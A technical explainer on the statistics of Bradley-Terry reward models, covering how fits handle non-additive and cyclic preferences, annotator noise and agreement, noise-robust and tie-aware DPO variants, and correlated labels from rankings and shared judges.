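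$$\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{the judges' own randomness}}+\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}.$$

The scores affect only the second part, so training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities. The average is over the pairs in the dataset, so a pair that judges compared ten times as often counts ten times as much.

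If the model is true, one set of scores brings every divergence to zero, so the weights don't matter in the long run. They do matter if the model is false, because they determine which pairs it gets wrong. The 70-70-75 example shows this effect with unlimited labels for every pair in the data.

| How often judges compared A with C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 70% | 70% | 75% |
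| Never | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| As often as the other pairs | 66% | 66% | 79% |
| Ten times as often | 64% | 64% | 76% |

A's fitted lead over C falls from 1.69 to 1.13 as comparisons of A with C become more common, so no row of predictions is the "correct" Bradley-Terry summary of these judges.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with 16 prompts and 16 responses. They began with probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, then added small cyclic preferences, chosen so that the closest Bradley-Terry scores stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, the network's typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data, so it approached the same scores in both cases. The average error in its predicted preference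 probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. The experiment confirms that a network can approach the best available scores and still mispredict the judges' preferences. The size of the remaining error depends on how strong a cycle the researchers chose to add.

They also describe a way to produce data that fits the model by construction. If a developer draws every preferred response from one distribution $p_+$ and, independently, every rejected response from another distribution $p_-$, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores, with $r(y)=\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$. A dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's can come close to this, but one that makes each preferred response by editing the rejected one does not, because the two responses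 are then related. Even when the strong and weak models' answers are independent, the scores measure how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one, and no judge needs to have compared the responses.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

The KL result describes the fitted probabilities. The ranking follows average win rates, as it does for players who all meet equally often, and this extends to responses that are sampled at unequal rates. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of comparisons between the two. At the best fit, where the loss has zero slope in each score, every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

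$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

Now suppose that the developer draws both responses in every pair independently from the same distribution, in which response $j$ has probability $d_j$. Then $w_{ij}$ is proportional to $d_i d_j$, and $d_i$ cancels from both sides. Adding a term for response $i$ against itself, which is $d_i/2$ on each side, leaves

$$\sum_j d_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j d_j\,p_{ij}.$$

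The right-hand side is the response's average win rate, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from the distribution $d$. The left-hand side is $G(r_i)$, where $G(t)=\sum_j d_j\,\sigma(t-r_j)$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

The result holds whether or not the model is true, but only under two conditions. First, pairs must come from independent draws. Uneven schedules, such as the one in Tang and colleagues' five-player example, violate this condition. Second, the scores must be free to take any value. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so for a real reward model the result is an approximation whose quality depends on how flexible the network is.

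Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result for uniformly drawn pairs in *Distributional Preference Learning* and used it to analyse what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the judge's identity and the instructions the judge received. A well-known Anthropic dataset combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both does not include which criterion applied. In each case, the fit combines judgments made under different hidden contexts by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

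That rule can treat a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, but a minority has a strong need for the information. Win rates reflect how many people prefer each answer but only weakly reflect how much it matters to them, so training steers the chatbot away from the topic. If users gave numerical ratings instead, ordinary regression would recover the average rating, in which a strong need can outweigh many mild dislikes. The researchers also point out that a voting rule encourages tactical voting, since a labeller who understands the system could gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

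The average win rate also depends on the opponents. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of judge.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, response 2 has the higher win rate. At 4%, response 1 does, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed and there is no shortage of data. Such a small change in sampling is enough because judges prefer response 2 to response 1 by only 50.2% to 49.8%. Overturning a clear majority would take a much larger change.

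The same researchers found a similar reversal with less contrived numbers. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for the answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated how the answers would rank in pairwise comparisons. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score, but with uniform sampling "not too likely" had the highest win rate, even though it was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled also changed which answer had the highest win rate. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so this is a calculation based on realistic disagreement, not a measurement of a real preference dataset.

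An analyst who doesn't believe the Bradley-Terry model can choose a ranking rule explicitly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several rules directly in terms of the preference probabilities and shows how to estimate each one with valid confidence intervals. One rule is the average win rate. Another finds the scores whose differences lie closest to the log-odds, with every pair weighted equally. The two rules give the same order if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but otherwise they can conflict. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 85%, while B beats C 99%. A has the higher average win rate, 72.5% against 69.5%. The log-odds rule puts B first, because the step from 85% to 99% is much larger in log-odds than the step from 40% to 60%.

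### A majority favourite in second place

Xing gives an example in which most judges prefer the better response in every pair, but the fitted ranking is still wrong. Responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see the difference between B and C but overlook much of what makes A better. The log-odds are therefore $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%.

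Fix C's score at zero and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the equations for the best fit are easy to solve for small gaps, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, $\sigma(t)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}$. The condition that A's predicted wins equal its actual wins becomes $2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon$, and the one for B becomes $2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon$. The solution is

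$$r_A=\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon,\qquad r_B=\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon.$$

Solving the exact equations with $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that judges will choose A over B 47% of the time, when the real figure is 60%. The order is reversed because B beats C so often that it wins 64% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%.

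The log-odds around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A sum to $\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$. For small gaps, the fit removes this sum by subtracting a third of it, $\tfrac{5}{3}\varepsilon$, from each link. This is more than A's lead of $\varepsilon$ over B, so the fit puts A behind B by $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$. In general, the fit splits the observed log-odds into an additive part, which it keeps, and a cyclic part, which it discards. Measured by the sum of squared values over the pairs, the cyclic part here makes up 31% of the total.

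Whether the reversal is an error depends on what the scores are for. If A's true score is 2, as the example assumes, the fit has failed. Someone who sees only the labels might reasonably defend ranking B above A, since B beats a random opponent more often than A does. But developers can't rely on the fit to put the majority's favourite first, even when there is a clear favourite and no cycle.

### How large the departure is in real votes

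Xing also measured the cyclic part in real data, using 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models have 31 degrees of freedom, because the zero point is arbitrary. The 74 log-odds therefore had 43 independent ways to depart from additivity.

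The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Chance alone would produce some cyclic part, because it keeps the observed log-odds from adding up exactly. To estimate how much, Xing fitted the Bradley-Terry model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes with the same number of votes per pair, and repeated the measurement on each. The average share was 2.5%, and 95% of the artificial sets fell below 3.5%. If the model were correct, a share of at least 4.2% would arise with a probability of about 0.008. A standard likelihood-ratio test gave a similar probability, 0.007.

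The result held when the minimum was 200 votes per pair ($p=0.008$) and, narrowly, when it was 50 ($p=0.046$). It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer statistically significant when sparsely compared pairs were included. Xing explains that ties pull every log-odds towards zero and so dilute the signal. That is plausible, but the rejection still depends on how ties, nearly a third of the votes, are counted. No single triangle stood out after allowing for the number examined, so the evidence comes from all the triangles combined.

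The departure is small in practice. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates (a fair coin flip carries one bit), compared with about 0.0058 bits for the 70-70-75 triangle. Part of the 0.0034 is noise, and Xing's rough correction for it leaves 0.0013 bits. For closely matched models, losses of 0.0034 and 0.0013 bits correspond to typical errors of about 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively, in the predicted win rate. An error of 2 points corresponds to about 14 Elo points, which is enough to swap neighbours on a leaderboard but too little to rank a weak model above a strong one. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found in a much larger set of Arena votes.

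This reassurance doesn't carry over to reward models, because Arena win rates pool thousands of prompts as well as thousands of voters. Pooling prompts can create a departure from additivity that no single prompt has. If three models answer half of all prompts equally well, and on the other half their answers score 4, 2 and 0, their win rates are the same 69%, 69% and 74% as in the example with indifferent judges. Pooling can also hide departures when cycles on different prompts run in opposite directions and cancel. The Arena figure could therefore be higher or lower than the figure for single responses to a single prompt.

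Measuring the latter would require at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair compared by many independent judges. Developers seldom collect such data. With true preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, it takes about 170 judgments per pair before the triangle sum of 0.60 is twice its standard error. A study could spread its labels over many prompts and look for an overall excess, as Xing did with models, but it would still need more than one judgment per pair, and the typical preference dataset has only one.

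## What the model assumes about noise

Besides additivity, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the rate at which judges disagree about a pair depends only on the gap between its two scores. The same logistic curve gives that rate for every prompt, pair and judge, so it must fit people comparing limericks as well as people comparing proofs, and specialists as well as tired beginners.

The steepness of the curve is arbitrary as long as it is the same for every comparison. If every judge became half as sensitive to quality, the fitted scores would shrink by half and the predictions would be as good as before. If judges are more sensitive on some prompts than on others, no single rescaling of the scores can correct for the difference. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) compares using the same curve for every prompt with using one rating system for chess, Go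 and poker, because preference datasets mix subjects that differ in how hard they are to judge.

### Strength of preference from rates of disagreement

Because the curve is fixed, the model infers how much better a response is from how often judges disagree about it.

| Judges who choose the preferred response | Odds | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
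| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in a spelling mistake, and 99% of judges choose the correctly spelled one. Two other answers differ in the dose of a drug. One dose is dangerous, but few judges check it, so only 55% choose the safe answer. The model assigns the first pair a score gap about 23 times as large as the second.

The inference from agreement to strength of preference is sound if every judgment carries random error of the same size, since a difference that nearly everyone detects must then be large compared with the error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a rough check on whether agreement tracks strength. It uses a dataset whose annotators marked how strongly they preferred a response, and tests whether some annotators' answers predict the direction of another's.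 Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the stated preferences were strong than where they were weak. This difference is in the expected direction, but the test had little room to show a larger one because agreement in the upper bands was already 100%.

A single label for a pair of responses can't show how often judges would disagree about it. The label is compatible with a preference probability of 51% or 99%, and if each response had its own freely fitted score, the gap between the two scores would grow without limit. A reward model estimates rates by treating different pairs as alike. Suppose its network represents 1,000 pairs in the same way, as a concise answer against a rambling one, and judges choose the concise answer in 750 of them. The network then learns a score gap of about 1.1 for all 1,000. It would learn the same gap if judges were unanimous on every pair, preferring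 the concise answer in 750 and the rambling one in 250. In such data, "noise" includes every difference between pairs that the network fails to represent.

### Four sources of a split vote

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least four things. The first is a close call, where the responses are almost equally good and small errors of perception decide the vote. The second is a careless or mistaken label from a judge who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The third is stable disagreement, where judges have different tastes and each would give the same answer again. The fourth is a large difference that only a judge who spends time or has expert knowledge will notice.

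| Source of the split | Would more care settle it? | Can the logistic curve represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | Rarely | Yes, as a small gap |
| Careless label | Yes | No, because errors cap agreement below 100% |
| Stable disagreement | No | Only if tastes are equally spread on every pair |
| Hidden difference | Often | No, the fit mistakes it for a close call |

Careless labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a pair that careful judges would decide by 99 to 1 comes out at about 89 to 11, and the implied score gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. A pair they would decide by 55 to 45 comes out at 54 to 46, and its gap falls only from 0.20 to 0.16. Rescaling the scores can't undo both changes, because the two gaps shrink by different proportions.

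Stable disagreement between judges is a less obvious case, because the logistic curve doesn't require any individual judge to change their mind. Sun and colleagues treat the errors in the random-utility derivation as each judge's fixed biases, so all the randomness comes from which judge sees the pair. The biases must still have the same spread for every pair, so judges' tastes would have to differ as widely over the placement of a comma as over a joke about religion. Pooling groups with different tastes generally violates this requirement, as in the example with indifferent judges.

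### When a large difference looks like a close call

Xing separates the hidden differences from the close calls with a model of attention. For a comparison $z$, the log-odds that judges choose the first response are

$$\ell_z=\eta_z+a_z\,\Delta_z.$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the true gap, the one judges would report after considering everything relevant. The attention $a_z\ge 0$ determines how strongly the gap affects the label. The default $\eta_z$ is a pull towards one response that doesn't depend on the gap, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the one with a familiar layout. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every default is zero and attention is the same everywhere.

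The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth its cost. If each unit of information costs a judge $\kappa$ and the judge chooses optimally, the log-odds equal a prior leaning plus the difference in payoff divided by $\kappa$. Attention is therefore $1/\kappa$. Xing derives the formula for a judge facing one particular state of the evidence, then uses it as a simplified description of labels in general.

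Some defaults cannot be detected from the data. Suppose judges like tidy formatting, and each response has a formatting appeal $b$ that adds to its log-odds against any opponent. If attention $a$ is equal everywhere, a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores are $aR+b$, where $R$ is the true value. The data pass the triangle test, yet a well-formatted response can outscore a better one. Unequal attention usually breaks additivity, and it produced the reversed ranking of A and B in Xing's earlier example.

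Xing then proves that labels alone cannot separate the gap, the attention and the default. Take any observed log-odds $\ell_{ij}$, choose any scores $v$ whatever, and choose any attention levels $a_{ij}\ge 0$. Now set each default to

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-a_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Substituting this into the model returns $\ell_{ij}$ exactly, so every set of scores is consistent with every dataset. For a pair that judges decide by 60% to 40%, the log-odds are 0.41, and all three of these explanations fit:

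| Explanation | True gap | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close call, judged with full attention | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| A large difference that most judges overlook | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A worse response with better presentation | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but it wouldn't help us choose between the rows. If we rule out defaults, we can tell from an uneven vote which response is better, because attention can't be negative. We still can't tell how much better, since any gap $v_i-v_j$ of the right sign fits the vote if attention is $\ell_{ij}/(v_i-v_j)$.

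The proof is short because the model has two free parameters for every comparison, which makes it flexible enough to fit any data. Restrictions would help. For instance, showing each pair in both orders cancels out a judge's tendency to choose the first response. A restriction on attention is much harder to justify, because a developer would need to know which flaws the judges overlook.

The result also undermines the common rule of seeking out uncertain pairs to label. Under Bradley-Terry, a label gives the most information about the gap when the vote is near 50-50. In Xing's model, the information per label is also proportional to the square of attention, so at an attention of 0.1, a label from an evenly split pair gives a hundredth of the information it would give at full attention.

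### An experiment with a known gap

Testing the model's assumptions requires comparisons whose true gap is known. Xing reanalyses such comparisons from a perception experiment published by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in 2017. In 31,854 trials, 25 people looked at two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap, which ran from −3 to 3, and recorded each person's choice, response time and eye movements.

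The pooled choices followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14, but individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to each person would give the same pair of bars a score gap six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive.

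Response times contained information about the size of the gap between the bars that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while one response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. The figure for choices is near zero because of the symmetrical design. Each bar was the better one equally often, so a vote for the left bar was equally likely at every gap size. The response time result is empirical, but 0.035 bits is so little that a developer would need many timed judgments to estimate a gap.

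Eye movements behaved somewhat like a default. At a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly the effect of one step in the gap. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

The experiment shows that people can differ widely in sensitivity even on a simple task, but it is indirect evidence about preference labelling. Unlike the task with the bars, many questions of tone or style have no correct answer. The slopes reflect effort and eyesight as well as attention. Response times would be much harder to interpret when judges compare essays, because reading time also depends on a response's length and difficulty.

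### How often judges of AI responses agree

OpenAI's contractors agreed on 73% to 77% of InstructGPT comparisons in 2022. Later studies report rates both above and below that, depending heavily on the task. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing pairs of responses to 300 prompts agreed close to 80% of the time, with ties allowed. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement on which argument was more persuasive, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and all agreed on 39% of items. This corresponds to 57% agreement between any two of them, well above the 25% expected by chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five judges assessed each conversation turn, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time.

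Filtering can change these agreement figures more than the judges do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is for the released data, and removing contested pairs before release raises kappa. The release of its predecessor, HelpSteer2, left out pairs with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included all of HelpSteer2's annotations and measured a kappa of 0.39. It measured 0.27 for MultiPref, another dataset with several judges per pair.

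Zhang and colleagues also looked at why judges disagreed. Judges favoured opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 50 such pairs from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply. Length was a factor in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, and an ambiguous prompt was a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which some judges may have missed, were a factor in 24% and 14%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste rather than judges' mistakes.

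However, that conclusion rests on researchers' reading of the pairs, which can't distinguish firm preferences from wavering ones the way repeated judgments can. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish a difference between those two rates, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, people reversed or dropped their own preferences about as often as InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other, so a good part of ordinary disagreement may not come from stable differences in taste.

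Some answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper distinguishes such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot. It accepts that a model can reasonably treat choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, but a random answer about a greeting has no preference behind it. The paper's evidence comes from ratings of single responses, and a rating can change a lot without reversing a comparison between two responses.

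Agreement rates also can't measure how good the judges are. Sun and colleagues consider a case where the true scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product of the judges' sensitivity and the spread of the scores. Judges label 67% of pairs correctly when that product is 1 and 78% when it is 2. A developer could get this increase by hiring more sensitive judges or by showing the same judges more varied responses.

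Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models made predictions about as decisively on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs with broad agreement, even when training used every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. In theory, the models should have given contested pairs smaller gaps between the two responses' scores. To do that for a new pair, a network has to predict from the text alone that the pair will divide people, and these networks evidently didn't learn to.

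Agreement between annotators can also rise when the responses stay the same. The language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. If a developer replaces human judges with such models, their greater consistency leads the preference model to fit larger score gaps, because its curve is fixed.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Several methods relax the assumption about noise, and each needs another assumption in its place. The simplest treats some labels as random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. Write $L$ for the ordinary loss on a pair as labelled and $L'$ for the loss with the label reversed. Their corrected loss is

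$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct label. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the two losses swap with probability $\varepsilon$. The terms in $L'$ cancel, and the coefficients of $L$ sum to $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$, which cancels with the denominator. The method was developed for DPO but also works for training reward models.

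An earlier method, conservative DPO, also assumes that labels are flipped at random, but it minimises $(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L'$. Because of the change of sign, it shrinks the gaps, whereas robust DPO enlarges them to undo the errors. The table shows the best-fitting gap with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and unlimited labels.

| Observed vote | Ordinary loss | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
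| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1.27 | 2.71 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | no finite gap |

If the assumed flip rate is too high for a pair, the corrected loss favors too large a gap between the two scores. If 10% of labels were flipped, no vote could exceed 90% in the long run, so a 95% vote makes the corrected loss fall without limit as the gap grows. A 75% vote that reflects honest differences in taste also produces too large a gap, because the correction treats some of the minority votes as misclicks.

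The theory treats the flip rate as known. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. In their experiments, their method outperformed ordinary and conservative DPO when they added noise to the labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested both corrections on a safety dataset with 10% to 30% of the labels randomly flipped. At the higher rates, the flips still caused noticeable damage under both corrections, though less than under ordinary DPO. Both tests used the kind of noise that the corrections assume.

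Annotators' errors may tend in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Part of this gap could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless judges do tend to miss harm, a symmetrical flip rate won't correct for it.

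### Allowing ties and different judges

Another fix is to let judges declare a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two items is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. If the first item's score exceeds the second's by $d$, the first wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and otherwise ties. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of winning and losing, and keeps the odds of a win against a loss at $e^d$, as in Bradley-Terry.

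Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO. Adding near-ties to the training data made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation, but the versions that model ties avoided that loss. These versions need an extra constant, which sets how often equally good responses tie. Chen and colleagues assume they tie half the time, which corresponds to $\alpha\approx 1.1$. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the same threshold model with $\alpha=0.5$, which implies a tie rate of only 24%. Their results changed little for values between 0.1 and 0.8, so the exact constant may not matter much for training.

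Using the same tie threshold for every pair does make models describe votes less accurately. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that the standard tie models made errors of more than 10% on ties in Chatbot Arena data. Letting the threshold vary between pairs of language models reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Tie models also assume that a tie means the responses are close in value. If a judge overlooks the dangerous dose and marks the two answers as equal, training pushes their scores together.

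A third option gives each judge a separate slope, so that judge $k$ prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(a_k d)$. This would suit the people in the bar experiment. It requires a record of who made each judgment and enough judgments from each person. It also assumes that all judges share the same scores and that each judge's slope is the same on every subject. Sun instead proposes a second network output $v$ for how hard a response is to evaluate, and divides the score gap by $\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_2^2)/2}$. Standard reward models in effect set every $v$ to 1. If $v$ can vary, Xing's problem returns, because doubling both the gap and the difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the network's assumptions about which responses resemble each other can separate the gap from the difficulty.

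### When the order of responses is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the correct order, without getting the size of the gaps between their scores right, because its purpose is to find good responses. Any increasing transformation of the true scores would therefore be enough, and a developer could even replace the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier.

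For one common use this is correct. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Stretching or squeezing the gaps never changes the pick. Policy training under a KL penalty is different. The policy that maximises the stage-two objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so each response's probability depends on the size of its score. The table takes three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=1$.

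| Scores of A, B and C | Best-of-$n$ pick | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | A | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | A | 49%, 44%, 7% |
| 4, 1, 0 | A | 94%, 5%, 2% |

The responses have the same order in all three rows, but the resulting policies are very different. A weak penalty magnifies such differences. If the scores equal the log-odds of the judges' preferences, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a 55% preference multiplies the odds by about 7 and a 75% preference by about 59,000. Any error in how the curve converts disagreement into a score gap affects the policy in the same way.

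Without the penalty, a policy that could choose its response to each prompt independently would always give the top-scoring one, so again only the order of the scores would matter. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another, and whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the sizes of the scores.

Even the correct order of responses isn't guaranteed. Sun and colleagues assume that judges choose the better response at least half the time, and more often as the true difference in quality grows. Their theorem also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of the labels. When two independent judges agree only 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, no model can match more than about 84%. The assumption about judges fails if most of them prefer a well-presented answer with a dangerous dose to a plain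 one with a safe dose. A reward model that learns their order perfectly will then pick the dangerous answer over the safe one, no matter how many responses it chooses from.

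## Which independence is assumed, and how data collection breaks it

Researchers use the word "independence" for at least four assumptions about preference data. A dataset can satisfy one and violate the others. Some violations only make the scores look more certain than they are, while others change the scores.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | Once the scores are known, one label says nothing about another | Rankings, shared judges, shared prompts |
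| Irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on offer | Near-duplicate responses |
| Independent draws | Both responses in a pair come separately from one distribution | Pairing a strong model with a weak one |
| Preferred-rejected independence | Given the prompt, the preferred response says nothing about the rejected one | Editing one response into the other |

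### A ranking of nine is not 36 labels

The Bradley-Terry loss assumes that labels are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. Labels derived from a ranking violate this assumption. If a judge has put A above B and B above C, the pair "A over C" adds no information. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so it holds at most 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent coin-flip labels.

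OpenAI encountered this problem with InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response could appear in up to eight separate updates, so one pass over the pairs was like several passes over the responses. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from a ranking together and averaged their losses. This improved accuracy on held-out data and required less computation, because the network had to process each response only once. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with longer rankings from dominating the loss.

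Averaging doesn't make the pairs independent, so an analyst still needs to know how much information they hold. Survey statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. For groups of $m$ observations with correlation $\rho$ between any two in a group, it is

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}.$$

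Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If the responses in a ranking are equally good, any three of them, A, B and C, are equally likely to come top, so A beats both B and C with probability 1/3. If the two comparisons were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The correlation between two comparisons of the same response is therefore 1/3. In a ranking of $K$ responses, each takes part in $K-1$ comparisons, so the design effect is $1+(K-2)/3=(K+1)/3$.

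For $K=9$, the design effect is 3.3, so the 36 pairs hold as much information as about 10.8 independent pairs. An analyst who treated all 36 as independent would report standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8. For $K=4$, the six pairs hold as much information as 3.6 independent pairs. A ranking of nine therefore holds three times as much information as a ranking of four, but InstructGPT's loss gives the two equal weight. With real judges, the effective number of pairs is lower, because a judge who misreads the prompt spoils the whole ranking.

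Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the correct scores as the amount of data grows. Their proof assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by having the judge pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Fitting that model to whole rankings uses the data modestly more efficiently. Their variance formulas imply that splitting loses about 12% of the information in a ranking of nine equally good responses and 6% in a ranking of four.

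Under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs that have no response in common are independent, so a ranking of nine responses contains four independent pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a developer could therefore get several independent labels from one judge by listing several copies of the same two responses, but considers it improbable that a person would rank the copies independently.

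### More labels from the same judges

Labels from one judge are correlated because the scores don't account for that judge's tastes. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses, and the average is 60%. If individual judges' rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the correlation between two labels from the same judge is about 0.02. The effect of even this small correlation grows with the number of labels per judge.

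| Judges | Labels per judge | Total labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 6,757 |
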